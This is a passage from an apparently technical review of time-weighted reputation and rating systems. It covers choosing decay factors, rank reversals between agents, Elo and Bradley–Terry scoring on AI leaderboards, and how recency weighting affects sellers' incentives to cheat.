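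These comparisons measure distance from the model's own estimate, because nobody observed the restaurants' true quality. Dai and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true quality. In the case with the most drift, the plain average was off by as much as a full star after 60 monthly reviews, while the filtered average's error levelled off at 0.2 to 0.4 stars in all the cases they tried. But they generated the ratings from the model that the filter assumes, so the filter was bound to do well. In their online survey of 239 people, 87% said they give recent reviews more weight. This shows that the rule matches people's intuitions, but it is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast.

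The study's main limitation is that it can't fully account for who writes reviews. The data don't record who avoided a restaurant or who ate there without posting a review. People tend to choose restaurants they expect to like, which raises ratings, while the decision to post a review could push ratings either way. If the mix of reviewers changes over time, ratings can drift even when the restaurant stays the same, and a score that favours recent ratings will reflect that drift. The model controls for observable traits, such as how often someone reviews and what kinds of restaurant they usually visit, but it can't correct for unobserved differences between reviewers.

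### Agents that switch between states

In a random walk, quality drifts gradually and may not return to its earlier level. Some agents instead switch between a few fixed behaviours, like a program that alternates between a normal mode and a "do not disturb" mode. ElSalamouny and colleagues represent such an agent with a hidden Markov model. The agent is in one of several states, each with its own probability of success, and has a fixed probability of moving from one state to another between interactions. Evaluators see the successes and failures but not the state.

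For agents of this kind, they derive the long-run error of a beta reputation score with exponential decay, defined as the mean squared difference between the score and the agent's true probability of success in its next interaction. The error increases as the score fluctuates more and as the true probability fluctuates more with the agent's changes of state. It decreases when the two rise and fall together. The formula also accounts for the score's starting values, which pull it toward 0.5. To use it, a designer needs to know the decay factor, the success probability in each state and the probabilities of moving between states.

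Their example agent has four states, in which it succeeds 100%, 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. At each step it stays in its current state with probability s, and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. The next table applies their formula to this agent and shows the square root of the error, which is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the score.

| Probability of staying in the same state (s) | Best decay factor | Error with that factor | Error without decay |
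|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No decay | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | No decay | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 1 | No decay | 0 | 0 |

When the agent changes state on most steps, its latest result is little help in predicting the next one, and the best forecast is its average over all states. At s = 0.25, every state is equally likely to come next regardless of the current one, so the lifetime average is exactly the right forecast. When states last longer, recent results reveal the current state, so discounting older ones improves the forecast. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that decay makes sense only when an agent's state changes fairly rarely. Decay also makes no sense if the state never changes.

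This result shows that discounting old ratings helps only when behaviour changes slowly compared with the rate at which ratings arrive, even though frequent change is the usual argument for discounting. A restaurant that changes its chef every two years may receive hundreds of ratings under each one, so discounting those from before the latest change can help. A courier whose speed depends on that day's traffic may perform differently at each delivery, and a long average will predict the next delivery better than recent ratings will.

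In the last two rows of the table, the error without decay falls from 0.38 for an agent that changes state once in a thousand interactions to zero for one that never does. This is because the formula assumes an endless history, in which even a very stable agent has passed through every state many times. Over 100 interactions, an agent with s = 0.999 has a 90% chance of not changing at all, so a lifetime average over that history would have a far lower error than the table shows.

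### Tests with changing providers

Huynh and colleagues compared FIRE with SPORAS in a simulated market of 100 service providers: 10 good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Three groups of 500 consumers chose providers with FIRE, with SPORAS, or at random. Each interaction gave the consumer between −10 and +10 units of utility, depending on the quality of the service. FIRE halved a rating's weight every five rounds, and each consumer kept at most its ten latest ratings of a provider.

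Six experiments each introduced one kind of change. In one, providers had a 10% chance per round of shifting their average performance by up to one unit. In another, they had a 2% chance per round of switching to a completely new quality profile. The other four replaced some of the providers or consumers, or moved them to new locations, which mattered because distant providers served consumers less well. Change lowered the performance of both models, but consumers using FIRE or SPORAS still gained about 3 to 6 units per interaction, except that SPORAS fell below this range when providers switched profiles. FIRE reached a steady level within the first few interactions in every experiment.

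These results show that FIRE copes with change, but they do not isolate the effect of its recency weights, because SPORAS also discounts old ratings. FIRE was already about 2 units ahead in a market where nothing changed, and recency weights could not have produced that lead. Huynh and colleagues attribute it to the way FIRE separates a consumer's own experience from other people's reports. This separation matters a great deal in their market because a provider that serves a nearby consumer well may serve a distant one badly.

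FIRE also had few ratings to weight. After ten rounds, a typical evaluation used 3.3 ratings, compared with 15.6 for SPORAS. With so few ratings, the decay factor has little influence on which provider ranks highest. Measuring that influence would require comparing FIRE with an otherwise identical version that weights all ratings equally.

### Choosing a decay factor

Designers have often picked the decay factor by hand. Jøsang and Ismail used 0.9 and 0.7 in their simulations of the beta reputation system, and ElSalamouny and colleagues found no basis in the literature for choosing a sensible value. They do quote a rule of thumb from Buchegger and Le Boudec, who designed a reputation system for peer-to-peer and mobile networks:

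r = 1 − 1/m

Here m is roughly the number of observations over which we can reasonably assume the agent's behaviour stays the same. If m is 10, r is 0.9, and if m is 100, r is 0.99. Under this rule, the weights in a long history add up to m, so the score never has more total weight behind it than m unfaded ratings would.

The rule does not include a way to estimate m, but m should be well below the typical time between changes. A memory as long as the average stay in a state mixes in too many ratings from the previous state. In the four-state example with s = 0.99, the agent stays in each state for 100 interactions on average. Setting m to 100 gives r = 0.99 and an error of 0.28, twice the error of 0.14 at the best factor of 0.87, which corresponds to an m of about 8.

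A designer who has past ratings can test decay factors by replaying each agent's history in order, predicting each rating from the ones before it, and recording the error. The designer picks the factor with the lowest average error, then checks it on later ratings not used to choose it, because the factor may otherwise fit chance patterns in the data. Restaurants, couriers and software programs may need different factors, and Dai and colleagues point out that the quality of a book or a film may not change at all.

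Such tests need a lot of data because most of the error in predicting a single rating is noise that no factor can remove. With q = 0.01, the mean squared error in predicting the next rating is 1.105 times the noise variance at the best factor, r = 0.905, and 1.139 times at r = 0.8. The prediction error at r = 0.8 is only 3% larger, although the error in estimating quality itself is 36% larger.

Which forecast scores best also depends on how error is measured. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, and each result is independent of the others. Average squared error is lowest for a forecast of 0.9, the true probability. Average absolute error, the average distance between forecast and result, is lowest for a forecast of 1, because success is more common than failure. Always predicting 1 gives an average absolute error of 0.10, compared with 0.18 for always predicting 0.9. If people will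 read the score as a probability or an average, squared error is the better test.

### Models that adjust to the agent

A fixed decay factor treats all agents alike, although some change more than others. An alternative is to fit a hidden Markov model to each agent's record and use it to predict the next result. Standard algorithms exist for estimating such models, and ElSalamouny and colleagues favour them in principle. But their paper uses one to represent how agents really behave, so it doesn't test how well a fitted model would predict.

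Another of their examples shows how such predictions would differ from decay. In its good state, an agent succeeds 95% of the time and has a 0.01 probability of leaving that state at each step. In its bad state, it succeeds 5% of the time and has a 0.25 probability of leaving. After a long run of successes, the model's forecast for the next interaction is 0.94. The table shows how that forecast and a time-weighted average with r = 0.9, starting from the same value, change if the agent then fails several times in a row.

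| Failures in a row | Hidden Markov model | Time-weighted average (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

In a hidden Markov model, a single failure is probably bad luck, since even a good spell includes some failures. Two in a row are very unlikely during a good spell, so after the second the agent has probably switched to a bad one. A time-weighted average lowers the score by the same proportion after each failure, because it doesn't include a description of bad spells. The hidden Markov model's advantage depends on knowing the states and their probabilities, and a dozen ratings of an agent are too few to estimate them.

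A less demanding approach keeps exponential decay but adjusts the decay factor to the agent's behaviour. In *An Adaptive Probabilistic Trust Model and its Evaluation*, Hang, Wang and Singh first tested rates set by hand. They simulated agents that recommend service providers, some of which gave honest advice for the first half of the simulation and false advice for the second. Without discounting, the estimated honesty of such an agent ended at 0.5, because half the evidence was still favourable. Discounting old evidence by 40% per cycle made the estimate fall faster and end well below 0.5, and discounting it by 80% made it fall faster still.

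Faster forgetting lowered certainty, which the model calculates as a separate number. At a rate of 80%, certainty stayed low throughout because the model kept little more than the latest cycle's evidence. Hang and colleagues left finding the best rate to future work.

Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, replaced the fixed rate with a measure they call "trust in history". Each time an evaluator has a new batch of dealings with an agent, it compares them with the agent's past record. A close match counts mostly as a confirmation of the record, and a poor match counts mostly as a contradiction. Batches with more evidence count for more. The evaluator then multiplies the old evidence by the share of confirmations so far, which starts at 0.9. An agent that behaves consistently therefore keeps most of its record, while an erratic one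 loses it quickly. (The paper's pseudocode reverses the two counts. This description follows its prose.)

Tests of the adaptive method covered six patterns of behaviour, with 50 dealings at each of 100 steps. When an agent turned bad halfway through, or its quality followed a random walk, fixed rates that faded old ratings quickly gave the best predictions. The Kalman formula would suggest this, because the average of 50 dealings contains little noise, so older dealings add little. Older ratings would help more for a seller who gets one rating at a time, because a single rating is noisier. The adaptive method was competitive without any tuning, although it was not always the most accurate.

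Every method failed on one pattern, in which the agent alternated between two steps of perfect behaviour and two steps of bad behaviour. Each method's predictions were off by about 0.5 on average, although predicting the opposite of what happened two steps earlier would always be right. Recency weights can only follow the level of an agent's behaviour, so they can't make use of a cycle.

The adaptive method beat every fixed rate when the agent had a constant 90% chance of performing well at each step. This is surprising because discounting old ratings should not help when behaviour doesn't drift. The likely reason is that Wang and colleagues measured absolute error. All 50 dealings in a step succeeded or failed together, so the best forecast by that measure was 1 rather than 0.9. Forecasts from any fixed rate average 0.9, while those from an adaptive rate can stay closer to 1.

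The same concern applies to their test on real data, the ratings of five Amazon sellers with between 60 and 452 ratings each. They predicted each rating from the earlier ones and again measured absolute error. The best fixed decay factor was 0.82, a half-life of 3.5 ratings, with an average error of 0.35. The adaptive method's error was 0.34. (In this test a higher "discount factor" means slower forgetting, whereas in their simulations it means faster forgetting.)

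The comparison favoured the fixed factor, because its value of 0.82 was chosen after all the ratings were known, while the adaptive method could use only the ratings available so far. Still, a difference of 0.01 across five sellers is too small to show that one method predicts better. On the paper's 0-to-1 scale, both errors equal about 1.4 stars out of five, so neither method predicted individual ratings well. The practical advantage of the adaptive method is that nobody has to choose a rate in advance.

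Evaluators can also use a drop in certainty under the adaptive method as a warning. When an agent in the simulations turned bad, certainty dropped sharply and stayed low while the old and new evidence conflicted, whereas with a fixed rate it dipped only briefly. Certainty also stayed low for agents that behaved erratically throughout, so an evaluator could avoid them even when their average looked acceptable. However, Wang and colleagues assume that agents do not change their behaviour in response to rewards or penalties, so their results concern only prediction, and a rate chosen to discourage cheating could be quite different.

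## How does time weighting change which agent ranks first?

Someone choosing between agents often needs only their order. A weighting rule can change every score without changing that order, but even a slight change in scores can put a different agent first. When the rule changes the order without any new ratings, the result is a rank reversal.

### Three agents with ten ratings each

Suppose three agents have ten ratings each, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failed in its first three interactions and has succeeded ever since. B has failed twice, some time apart. C failed only in its latest interaction.

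| Agent | Ratings, oldest first | Lifetime average | r = 0.9 | r = 0.8 | Last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.801 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.815 | 0.838 | 0.80 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.846 | 0.776 | 0.80 |

Agent C has the best lifetime average and agent A the worst. A decay factor of 0.9 narrows the gaps without changing the order, and a factor of 0.8 reverses the order.

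The points at which the agents change places follow from the weights of their failures. All three have ten ratings, so the total weight is the same for each, and the agent whose failures weigh least has the highest score. The newest rating has weight 1, the one before it r, and the oldest r⁹. The failures therefore weigh:

A: r⁷ + r⁸ + r⁹

B: r³ + r⁷

C: 1

A and B tie when r⁸ + r⁹ = r³. Dividing by r³ gives r⁵ + r⁶ = 1, which holds at r ≈ 0.881. A and C tie when r⁷ + r⁸ + r⁹ = 1, at r ≈ 0.871, and B and C tie when r³ + r⁷ = 1, at r ≈ 0.863.

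| Decay factor r | Half-life, in ratings | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.881 | More than 5.5 | C, B, A |
| 0.871 to 0.881 | 5.0 to 5.5 | C, A, B |
| 0.863 to 0.871 | 4.7 to 5.0 | A, C, B |
| Below 0.863 | Less than 4.7 | A, B, C |

Shortening the half-life from six ratings to four would reverse the ranking, and both values are reasonable. Dai and colleagues' Yelp estimates imply a half-life of about five reviews for a restaurant that gets one review per quarter, which is almost exactly the half-life at which A overtakes C.

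The thirty ratings alone aren't enough to tell which ranking is right. If the agents never change, C's failure is probably bad luck and C is the best choice, but if they do change, A's seven successes in a row may matter more than its poor start.

With a window of five ratings, A ranks first and B and C tie, because the ranking depends on how many failures are in the window, not on where they fall within it. C failed in its latest interaction and B failed three interactions earlier, but each has one failure among its last five ratings. B and C tie in every window of four to seven ratings, and no window of any length gives the order A, B, C without a tie.

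### What makes a ranking reverse

Windows do provide a simple test of whether a ranking is safe. Let S₁ be an agent's total over its latest rating, S₂ the total over its latest two, and so on up to Sₙ for all n ratings. Exponential decay then gives

weighted sum = (1−r) × (S₁ + rS₂ + r²S₃ + … + rⁿ⁻²Sₙ₋₁) + rⁿ⁻¹Sₙ

If two agents have the same number of ratings and one is ahead or level in every window, no decay factor can rank the other higher, because every multiplier is positive. A is ahead of C in windows of up to seven ratings, level at eight, and behind at nine and ten, so their order depends on the decay factor. An operator could run this check before choosing a factor.

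For longer records, it helps to think about the average age of the evidence. Suppose an agent's ratings rise in a straight line. Its lifetime average then equals its level halfway through its history. Its time-weighted average equals its level at the weighted mean age of its ratings, which is r/(1−r) ratings ago for a long history, or 9 at r = 0.9. Moving from one average to the other raises the score by

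improvement per rating × (mean age with equal weights − mean age with decay)

Recency weighting raises an improving agent's score but leaves a steady rival's score the same. The improving agent overtakes the rival if this gain exceeds the rival's lead in lifetime average. The table shows the largest lead an agent can overcome if its ratings improve by 0.2 in total from first to last.

| Number of ratings | r = 0.99 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.8 |
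|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.082 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.098 | 0.099 |

The gain can't exceed half the total improvement, so it is at most 0.1 here. With ten ratings, even a fast decay overturns only small leads, because there is little old evidence to discount. With a thousand ratings, a slow decay overturns nearly as large a lead as a fast one. A, B and C change places despite their short records because their successes and failures are bunched, which makes their trends much steeper than 0.2.

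As with the Yelp reviews, however, a trend may come from the raters rather than the agent. In *Unravelling the Dynamics of Online Ratings*, Spinelli and Crovella (2018) followed films through their first 200 ratings on three platforms. Average ratings rose on Rotten Tomatoes, fell on Twitter, and fell then rose on Amazon. These differences persisted even for the same films. Using a model to separate the possible causes, they attributed about half of the change to a shifting mix of raters, whose individual standards stayed much the same.

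Discounting old ratings would tend to raise a film's score on Rotten Tomatoes and lower it on Twitter. It would also reorder films within each platform, because not all films follow the platform's trend. On Rotten Tomatoes, the rise in ratings over time came mainly from groups that made up about 45% of the films, and these films would move up past the rest.

### Equal agents that swap places

Rankings also change when no agent's quality has changed. This rank volatility occurs because a model that discounts old ratings faster averages out less noise, so the order of agents with similar quality keeps shifting as new ratings arrive.

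If two agents have equal and constant quality and each get one rating per round, the difference between their time-weighted averages after each round is r times the previous difference plus new noise. Successive differences therefore have a correlation of r. If the noise is roughly normal, the chance that the agents swap places in any given round is arccos(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

The next table shows this alongside the chance that an agent with an 80% success rate ranks above one with an 85% rate. That chance depends on the effective sample size.

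| Decay factor r | Effective sample size | Average rounds between swaps, equal agents | Chance that the 80% agent ranks above the 85% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 5 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 7 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 10 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 22 | 9% |

Under a lifetime average, agents swap ranks less often as their records grow. Two equal agents swap about once in 31 rounds when each has 100 ratings, and about once in 99 rounds when each has 1,000. Over their first thousand rounds they swap about 20 times, compared with about 140 times under recency weighting with r = 0.9.

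Chance has the most influence on first place when many agents compete for it. Suppose 100 sellers all have a true quality of 4.0 stars, and individual ratings vary around that value with a standard deviation of one star. The highest of the 100 scores averages about 4.58 at r = 0.9 and 4.18 at r = 0.99. A buyer who picks the leader gets a 4.0-star seller in both cases, but the faster decay at r = 0.9 makes the lucky seller look much better than the others.

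### Busy agents and idle ones

In the examples so far, every agent receives ratings at the same pace. When the pace differs, the ranking can depend on whether ratings lose weight with each new rating or with each passing day.

Suppose a busy seller gets ten ratings a day. Five days ago all ten were failures, and the 50 ratings since then have been successes. An idle seller gets one rating every 30 days, and its one failure was 180 days ago, six ratings back. Both have long and otherwise perfect records.

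| Scoring rule | Busy seller | Idle seller |
|---|---|---|
| Decay per rating, r = 0.9 | 0.997 | 0.947 |
| Decay per day, half-life 30 days | 0.980 | 0.992 |
| Decay per day, with a beta prior | 0.977 | 0.746 |
| Decay per day, lower confidence bound | 0.968 | 0.432 |

With decay per rating, the busy seller ranks first because last week's failures have little weight after its newer sales, while the idle seller's half-year-old failure still has 5% of the total weight. Decay per day puts the idle seller first, because its failure has decayed for six half-lives and the busy seller's failures are still recent.

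The idle seller could easily lose its lead in the second row. Its effective sample size is 3, compared with 866 for the busy seller, so a single failure tomorrow would take away a large part of its score. The scores in the last two rows account for this difference in evidence.

A prior, such as the one success and one failure that the beta reputation system adds to each record, pulls hardest on an agent with little total weight. A lower confidence bound ranks agents by a cautious estimate of their quality. The essay *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* recommends the Wilson bound, which for a success rate p based on N ratings is

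lower bound = [p + z²/(2N) − z√(p(1−p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table uses the time-weighted average for p and the effective sample size for N. Both methods put the busy seller back in first place.

A companion essay, *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, adds one imaginary rating at each star level and then takes a lower bound on the average rating. By its formula, a seller with a single five-star rating scores 2.40, while a seller with 90 five-star and 10 four-star ratings scores 4.72, although the first has the higher average.

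Neither a prior nor a bound changes the order of A, B and C, because the three have equal amounts of evidence. Either method lowers or compresses their scores, but the scores still cross at the same decay factors as before. Priors and bounds prevent reversals caused by too few ratings, but not those caused by trends in the ratings.

When ratings decay with time, the score of a good agent that trades rarely moves back toward the prior, and the agent falls in the ranking. New agents also start low, and a buyer who always picks the top-ranked agent will never give them the ratings they need to rise.

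### A simulated data market

A ranking influences who gets the next sale and therefore the next rating. Yamamoto and Hayashi (2025), in *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets*, simulated this feedback in a market where manufacturers buy and sell datasets that buyers can't inspect in advance. The simulation had 2,000 providers and 2,000 buyers and ran for 120 monthly steps.

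Providers chose between four strategies, which emphasised trust, price, quality or a balance of these. Buyers chose between three. Both groups learned by trial and error which strategies paid off. After each purchase the buyer left a review between 0 and 1, and one of five reputation systems turned the reviews into scores:

- Time-decay is a time-weighted average with a half-life of 25.
- Bayesian-beta is a beta reputation score without forgetting, adjusted for the amount of evidence.
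- PageRank, Google's method for scoring web pages by their links, scores providers by who buys from them.
- PowerTrust gives more weight to the reviews of the most trusted buyers.
- PeerTrust multiplies the time-decay weight by a factor that reflects the review, the buyer's trustworthiness and the quality of the data.

A sixth market, which had no reputation system, had the lowest total profits but the highest average data quality, because its buyers relied only on the quality and price they could observe. PageRank produced the highest profits and the lowest quality, with sales concentrated on a few providers. Time-decay, Bayesian-beta and PeerTrust kept quality moderate and stable, and prices in those markets followed quality fairly closely. Yamamoto and Hayashi judged PeerTrust the best of the five systems and combined it with parts of Bayesian-beta in a hybrid that matched price to quality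 even more closely.

The comparison between Time-decay and Bayesian-beta, which never discounts old reviews, comes closest to testing recency weighting here. The two were in the same group on quality and on pricing. One likely reason is that the decay was slow. If the half-life is in monthly steps and a provider gets reviews at a steady rate, its score after ten years is as precise as an equal-weight average of 67 months of reviews. Another is that a buyer's review depended partly on the provider's existing reputation, so old reviews still influenced new ones after their own weight had faded.

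Yamamoto and Hayashi compared market outcomes, so their results don't show how often the systems ranked providers differently. They also tried only one half-life and did no sensitivity analysis. A market with a half-life of three months might behave differently.

### Measured changes in rank order

Few studies measure rank order directly. The usual tool is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

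*Online Reputation Model Using Moving Window* (Azzeh, 2017) compares how several scoring rules rank films using ratings from MovieLens. Azzeh's own rule slides a window of ten ratings along a film's history and gives more weight to ratings from periods when opinion was stable. Its ranking agreed slightly with the plain average's among the top films, and hardly at all over longer lists. Azzeh took the low agreement as a good sign because it showed that his model was different, but a random ranking would also show almost no agreement with the plain average. The agreement is also surprisingly low for two averages of the same ratings.

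His rule predicted held-out ratings better than the plain average. Its mean absolute error was 0.80 stars versus 0.91 on the smallest of three datasets, and 0.73 versus 0.79 on the largest. Part of this gain may come from the use of absolute error, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The weights depend on stability rather than age, so the study shows that reweighting can reorder a list, but not how much recency weighting would reorder it.

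In Leberknight, Sen and Chiang's *On the Volatility of Online Ratings*, the volatility of a product's past ratings determines how quickly they lose weight. Each product therefore has its own decay factor, so ranks can also reverse when only one product's factor changes. In the three-agent example, C leads A by 0.846 to 0.801 when both have a factor of 0.9, but A leads by 0.801 to 0.776 if only C's factor changes to 0.8.

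Other evidence suggests that the scoring rule sometimes matters little. McGlohon, Glance and Reiter (*Star Quality*, 2010) collected 8 million product reviews and 1.5 million merchant reviews, and tested several estimators of true quality by how well they ranked pairs. The estimators' performance on pairs of films rated on Netflix was "surprisingly similar". The paper is mainly about biased reviewers and combining sites that use different scales, but this result fits the analysis above, since a film doesn't change and a popular one has enough ratings for most sensible averages to agree.

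### Elo and Bradley–Terry scores on AI leaderboards

Designers of leaderboards for AI language models have had to choose between a score that favours recent results and one that ignores their order. On Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023 and now called Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, so the ratings are wins and losses against other agents.

The site first used Elo, a system devised for chess. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

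E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the vote, A's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K scales these changes.

Suppose two models, A and B, start with equal Elo ratings and K = 32, then play each other four times and win two games each. If A wins the first two and B the last two, B finishes about 11 points ahead. If the order is reversed, A finishes about 11 points ahead.

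In Elo ratings, K acts as a decay factor. When a model plays evenly matched opponents whose ratings are fixed, each game multiplies the influence of earlier ones by about 1 − 0.00144K. That gives a half-life of about 15 games at K = 32, the usual value for novice chess players, and 30 games at K = 16, the usual value for experienced ones. Even if the model never changes, chance then gives its rating a standard deviation of about 53 points at K = 32 and 37 at K = 16. By comparison, the models in third to seventh place on the December 2023 leaderboard were within 16 points of one another.

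*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of game order by simulating 1,000 games between two models and reshuffling the results. When one model won at least 60% of the games, Elo ranked the pair reliably. When the win rate was close to 50%, the order of the games often decided which model came first, and a larger K strengthened this effect. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 reshuffles generally stabilised them. In one three-model test with K = 16, the slightly weaker of two similar models led by 41 points in a single sequence but trailed by 7 after averaging.

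The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration in which replaying real votes from Chatbot Arena in reverse order also gave substantially different ratings.

*Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explains why the group replaced online Elo with the Bradley–Terry model. Recent games should count for more in chess because players improve and decline, but most language models stay fixed after release. The group also had every vote in one place, so it didn't need a system that updates one game at a time. Bradley–Terry assigns each model a constant strength and finds the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the result.

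Switching from online Elo to Bradley–Terry barely changed the ranking, because the site had already been averaging Elo over 1,000 random orders. The main gain was in the confidence intervals, which had been too wide. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) gives the theoretical reason to prefer Bradley–Terry. If a model's true strength is fixed, the Bradley–Terry estimate converges to it as votes accumulate, but the online Elo score does not.

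*SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, also uses Bradley–Terry because online Elo ratings can depend on the order of comparisons. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports Elo ratings but adds Bradley–Terry scores for the same reason.

Arena still uses the method. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, published the ranking code, which fits a Bradley–Terry model and reweights the data to treat models with fewer votes fairly. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began correcting the fit for two biases in a new source of votes, one of which favoured the answer on the left. To deal with near-ties, Arena shows a rank spread beside each model's rank, which is the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow.

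The assumption of constant strength is still open to question. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models, and rejected it for all eight. This doesn't prove that the language models changed, because the test would also reject Bradley–Terry if a single number per language model couldn't describe who beats whom. For example, one may beat another at coding and lose to it at poetry.

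Tang and colleagues also found that Elo often predicted the next result better than more complex systems, and they showed mathematically why it can perform well when skills drift. But on the Chatbot Arena votes, the five systems they compared were almost equally accurate, and ordinary Bradley–Terry was not among them. They also warn that if some pairs meet more often than others, Elo can rank agents in the wrong order even after unlimited games with very small steps. In that limit Elo converges to the Bradley–Terry solution, which ignores the order of games, so ignoring order does not prevent these ranking errors.

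Leaderboards can also handle change by splitting an agent's record at the point where the agent changed. When LMSYS adopted Bradley–Terry, it stopped pooling votes for different versions of the same commercial model. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 then scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that the older version would win 57% of the time against the newer one. LMSYS cautioned that the mix of users might also have changed, and brought the older version back to collect new votes. Separate entries gave each version its own rank, whereas a decay factor would have gradually moved a single GPT-4 score from the March version's level toward the June version's.

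Discarding ratings from before an agent changed works when the date of the change is known, which is common for software but rare for restaurants. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. If those votes come from anonymous testing before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena has also occasionally used a time window. On July 12, 2026, it recalculated the scores of one model, Claude Fable 5, on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward, while the other models kept their full records.

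## Does weighting recent ratings keep agents honest?

A rating system counters moral hazard, the temptation to cheat unobserved, only if a seller who cheats loses more on future sales than they gain on the current one. The weighting rule affects that loss because it determines how far one bad rating lowers the score and for how long. Economists have studied the problem mostly with theoretical models and simulations, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about buyers.

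### How a lifetime average stops rewarding honesty

*Evaluation and Design of Online Cooperative Feedback Mechanisms for Reputation Management* (Fan, Tan and Whinston, 2005) models a seller who repeatedly offers the same item to different buyers. An honest sale earns a rating of +1 and a dishonest one −1. Buyers pay the item's value multiplied by the seller's score, so a seller with a score of 0.5 gets half the full price. The seller knows this and maximises total profit, valuing a dollar earned one sale later at δ dollars today. A higher discount factor δ means a more patient seller.

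Suppose the item is worth $1, cheating saves the seller $0.20, and δ is 0.9. Under a lifetime average, the rating from sale t makes up 1/t of the next score. Cheating turns that rating from +1 into −1, so it lowers the next price by 2/t dollars, the price after that by 2/(t+1), and so on. The total loss, valued at the time of sale t, is

loss from cheating = 2 × (δ/t + δ²/(t+1) + δ³/(t+2) + …)

Because the price is proportional to the score, this loss doesn't depend on the seller's current score or later behavior, so the seller only has to compare it with the $0.20 saved.

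| Sale | Loss from cheating | Saving from cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.61 | $0.20 | Honesty |
| 10 | $1.13 | $0.20 | Honesty |
| 50 | $0.31 | $0.20 | Honesty |
| 81 | $0.202 | $0.20 | Honesty |
| 82 | $0.1997 | $0.20 | Cheating |
| 100 | $0.17 | $0.20 | Cheating |

The seller is honest for 81 sales and cheats from then on. A more patient seller, with δ = 0.99, stays honest for about 900 sales but then cheats too, because the loss from cheating shrinks toward zero while the saving stays the same.

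These figures depend on how buyers turn ratings into prices. If a dishonest sale earned a 0 instead of a −1, each lie would cost the seller half as much, and the seller would stop being honest before the fortieth sale. The buyers in the model also react very slowly. After 81 honest sales followed by 27 dishonest ones, the seller's score is still 0.5, so the next buyer pays half the full price for an item that will certainly be bad. Buyers who could see the dates of the ratings would pay much less.

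Fan and colleagues reach a similar result for a score that adds up ratings, like eBay's feedback score. They assume that each extra point raises the price by less than the one before, so a seller with a high enough total gains by cheating at least once. Repeated cheating is harder because eBay also shows the number of negative ratings, and they assume that buyers react more and more strongly as that number grows.

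### A fixed weight for the newest rating

Fan and colleagues propose exponential smoothing, which is a time-weighted average with a constant decay factor r. The newest rating always makes up 1 − r of the score. If w stands for that share, cheating lowers the next price by 2w dollars, the following one by 2wr, then 2wr², and so on. Discounting these losses and adding them up gives

loss from cheating = 2wδ / (1 − δr)

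The number of past sales doesn't appear in this formula, so the loss is the same at the thousandth sale as at the first. With δ = 0.9 and r = 1 − w, the seller stays honest if

1.8w / (0.1 + 0.9w) > 0.2

Multiplying out gives 1.62w > 0.02, so w must exceed 1/81, or about 0.0123. This threshold nearly equals the newest rating's share of the lifetime average when honesty ends. Exponential smoothing keeps that share from falling further.

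The requirement is mild, since any decay factor r below 0.988 meets it. That limit corresponds to a half-life of 56 ratings and an effective sample size of 161. At r = 0.9, cheating costs the seller $0.95, nearly five times what it saves. Many decay factors chosen for accurate prediction would therefore also keep this seller honest, but some would not. If quality drifts so slowly that each move is a hundredth the size of the noise in a rating, the best forecast gives the newest rating a long-run weight of only 0.01. This corresponds to a decay factor of 0.99, which is above the limit, so cheating would be profitable.

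Sellers who plan to leave the market need a stronger incentive to stay honest, because they have fewer future sales to lose. In the same example, a weight of 0.0125 on the newest rating keeps a permanent seller honest, but a seller with a known leaving date would cheat on the last 39 sales. A weight of 0.05 reduces this to the last three. Above 0.111, the seller cheats only on the final sale, when their score no longer matters. The same applies to sellers who plan to drop their account and return under a new one.

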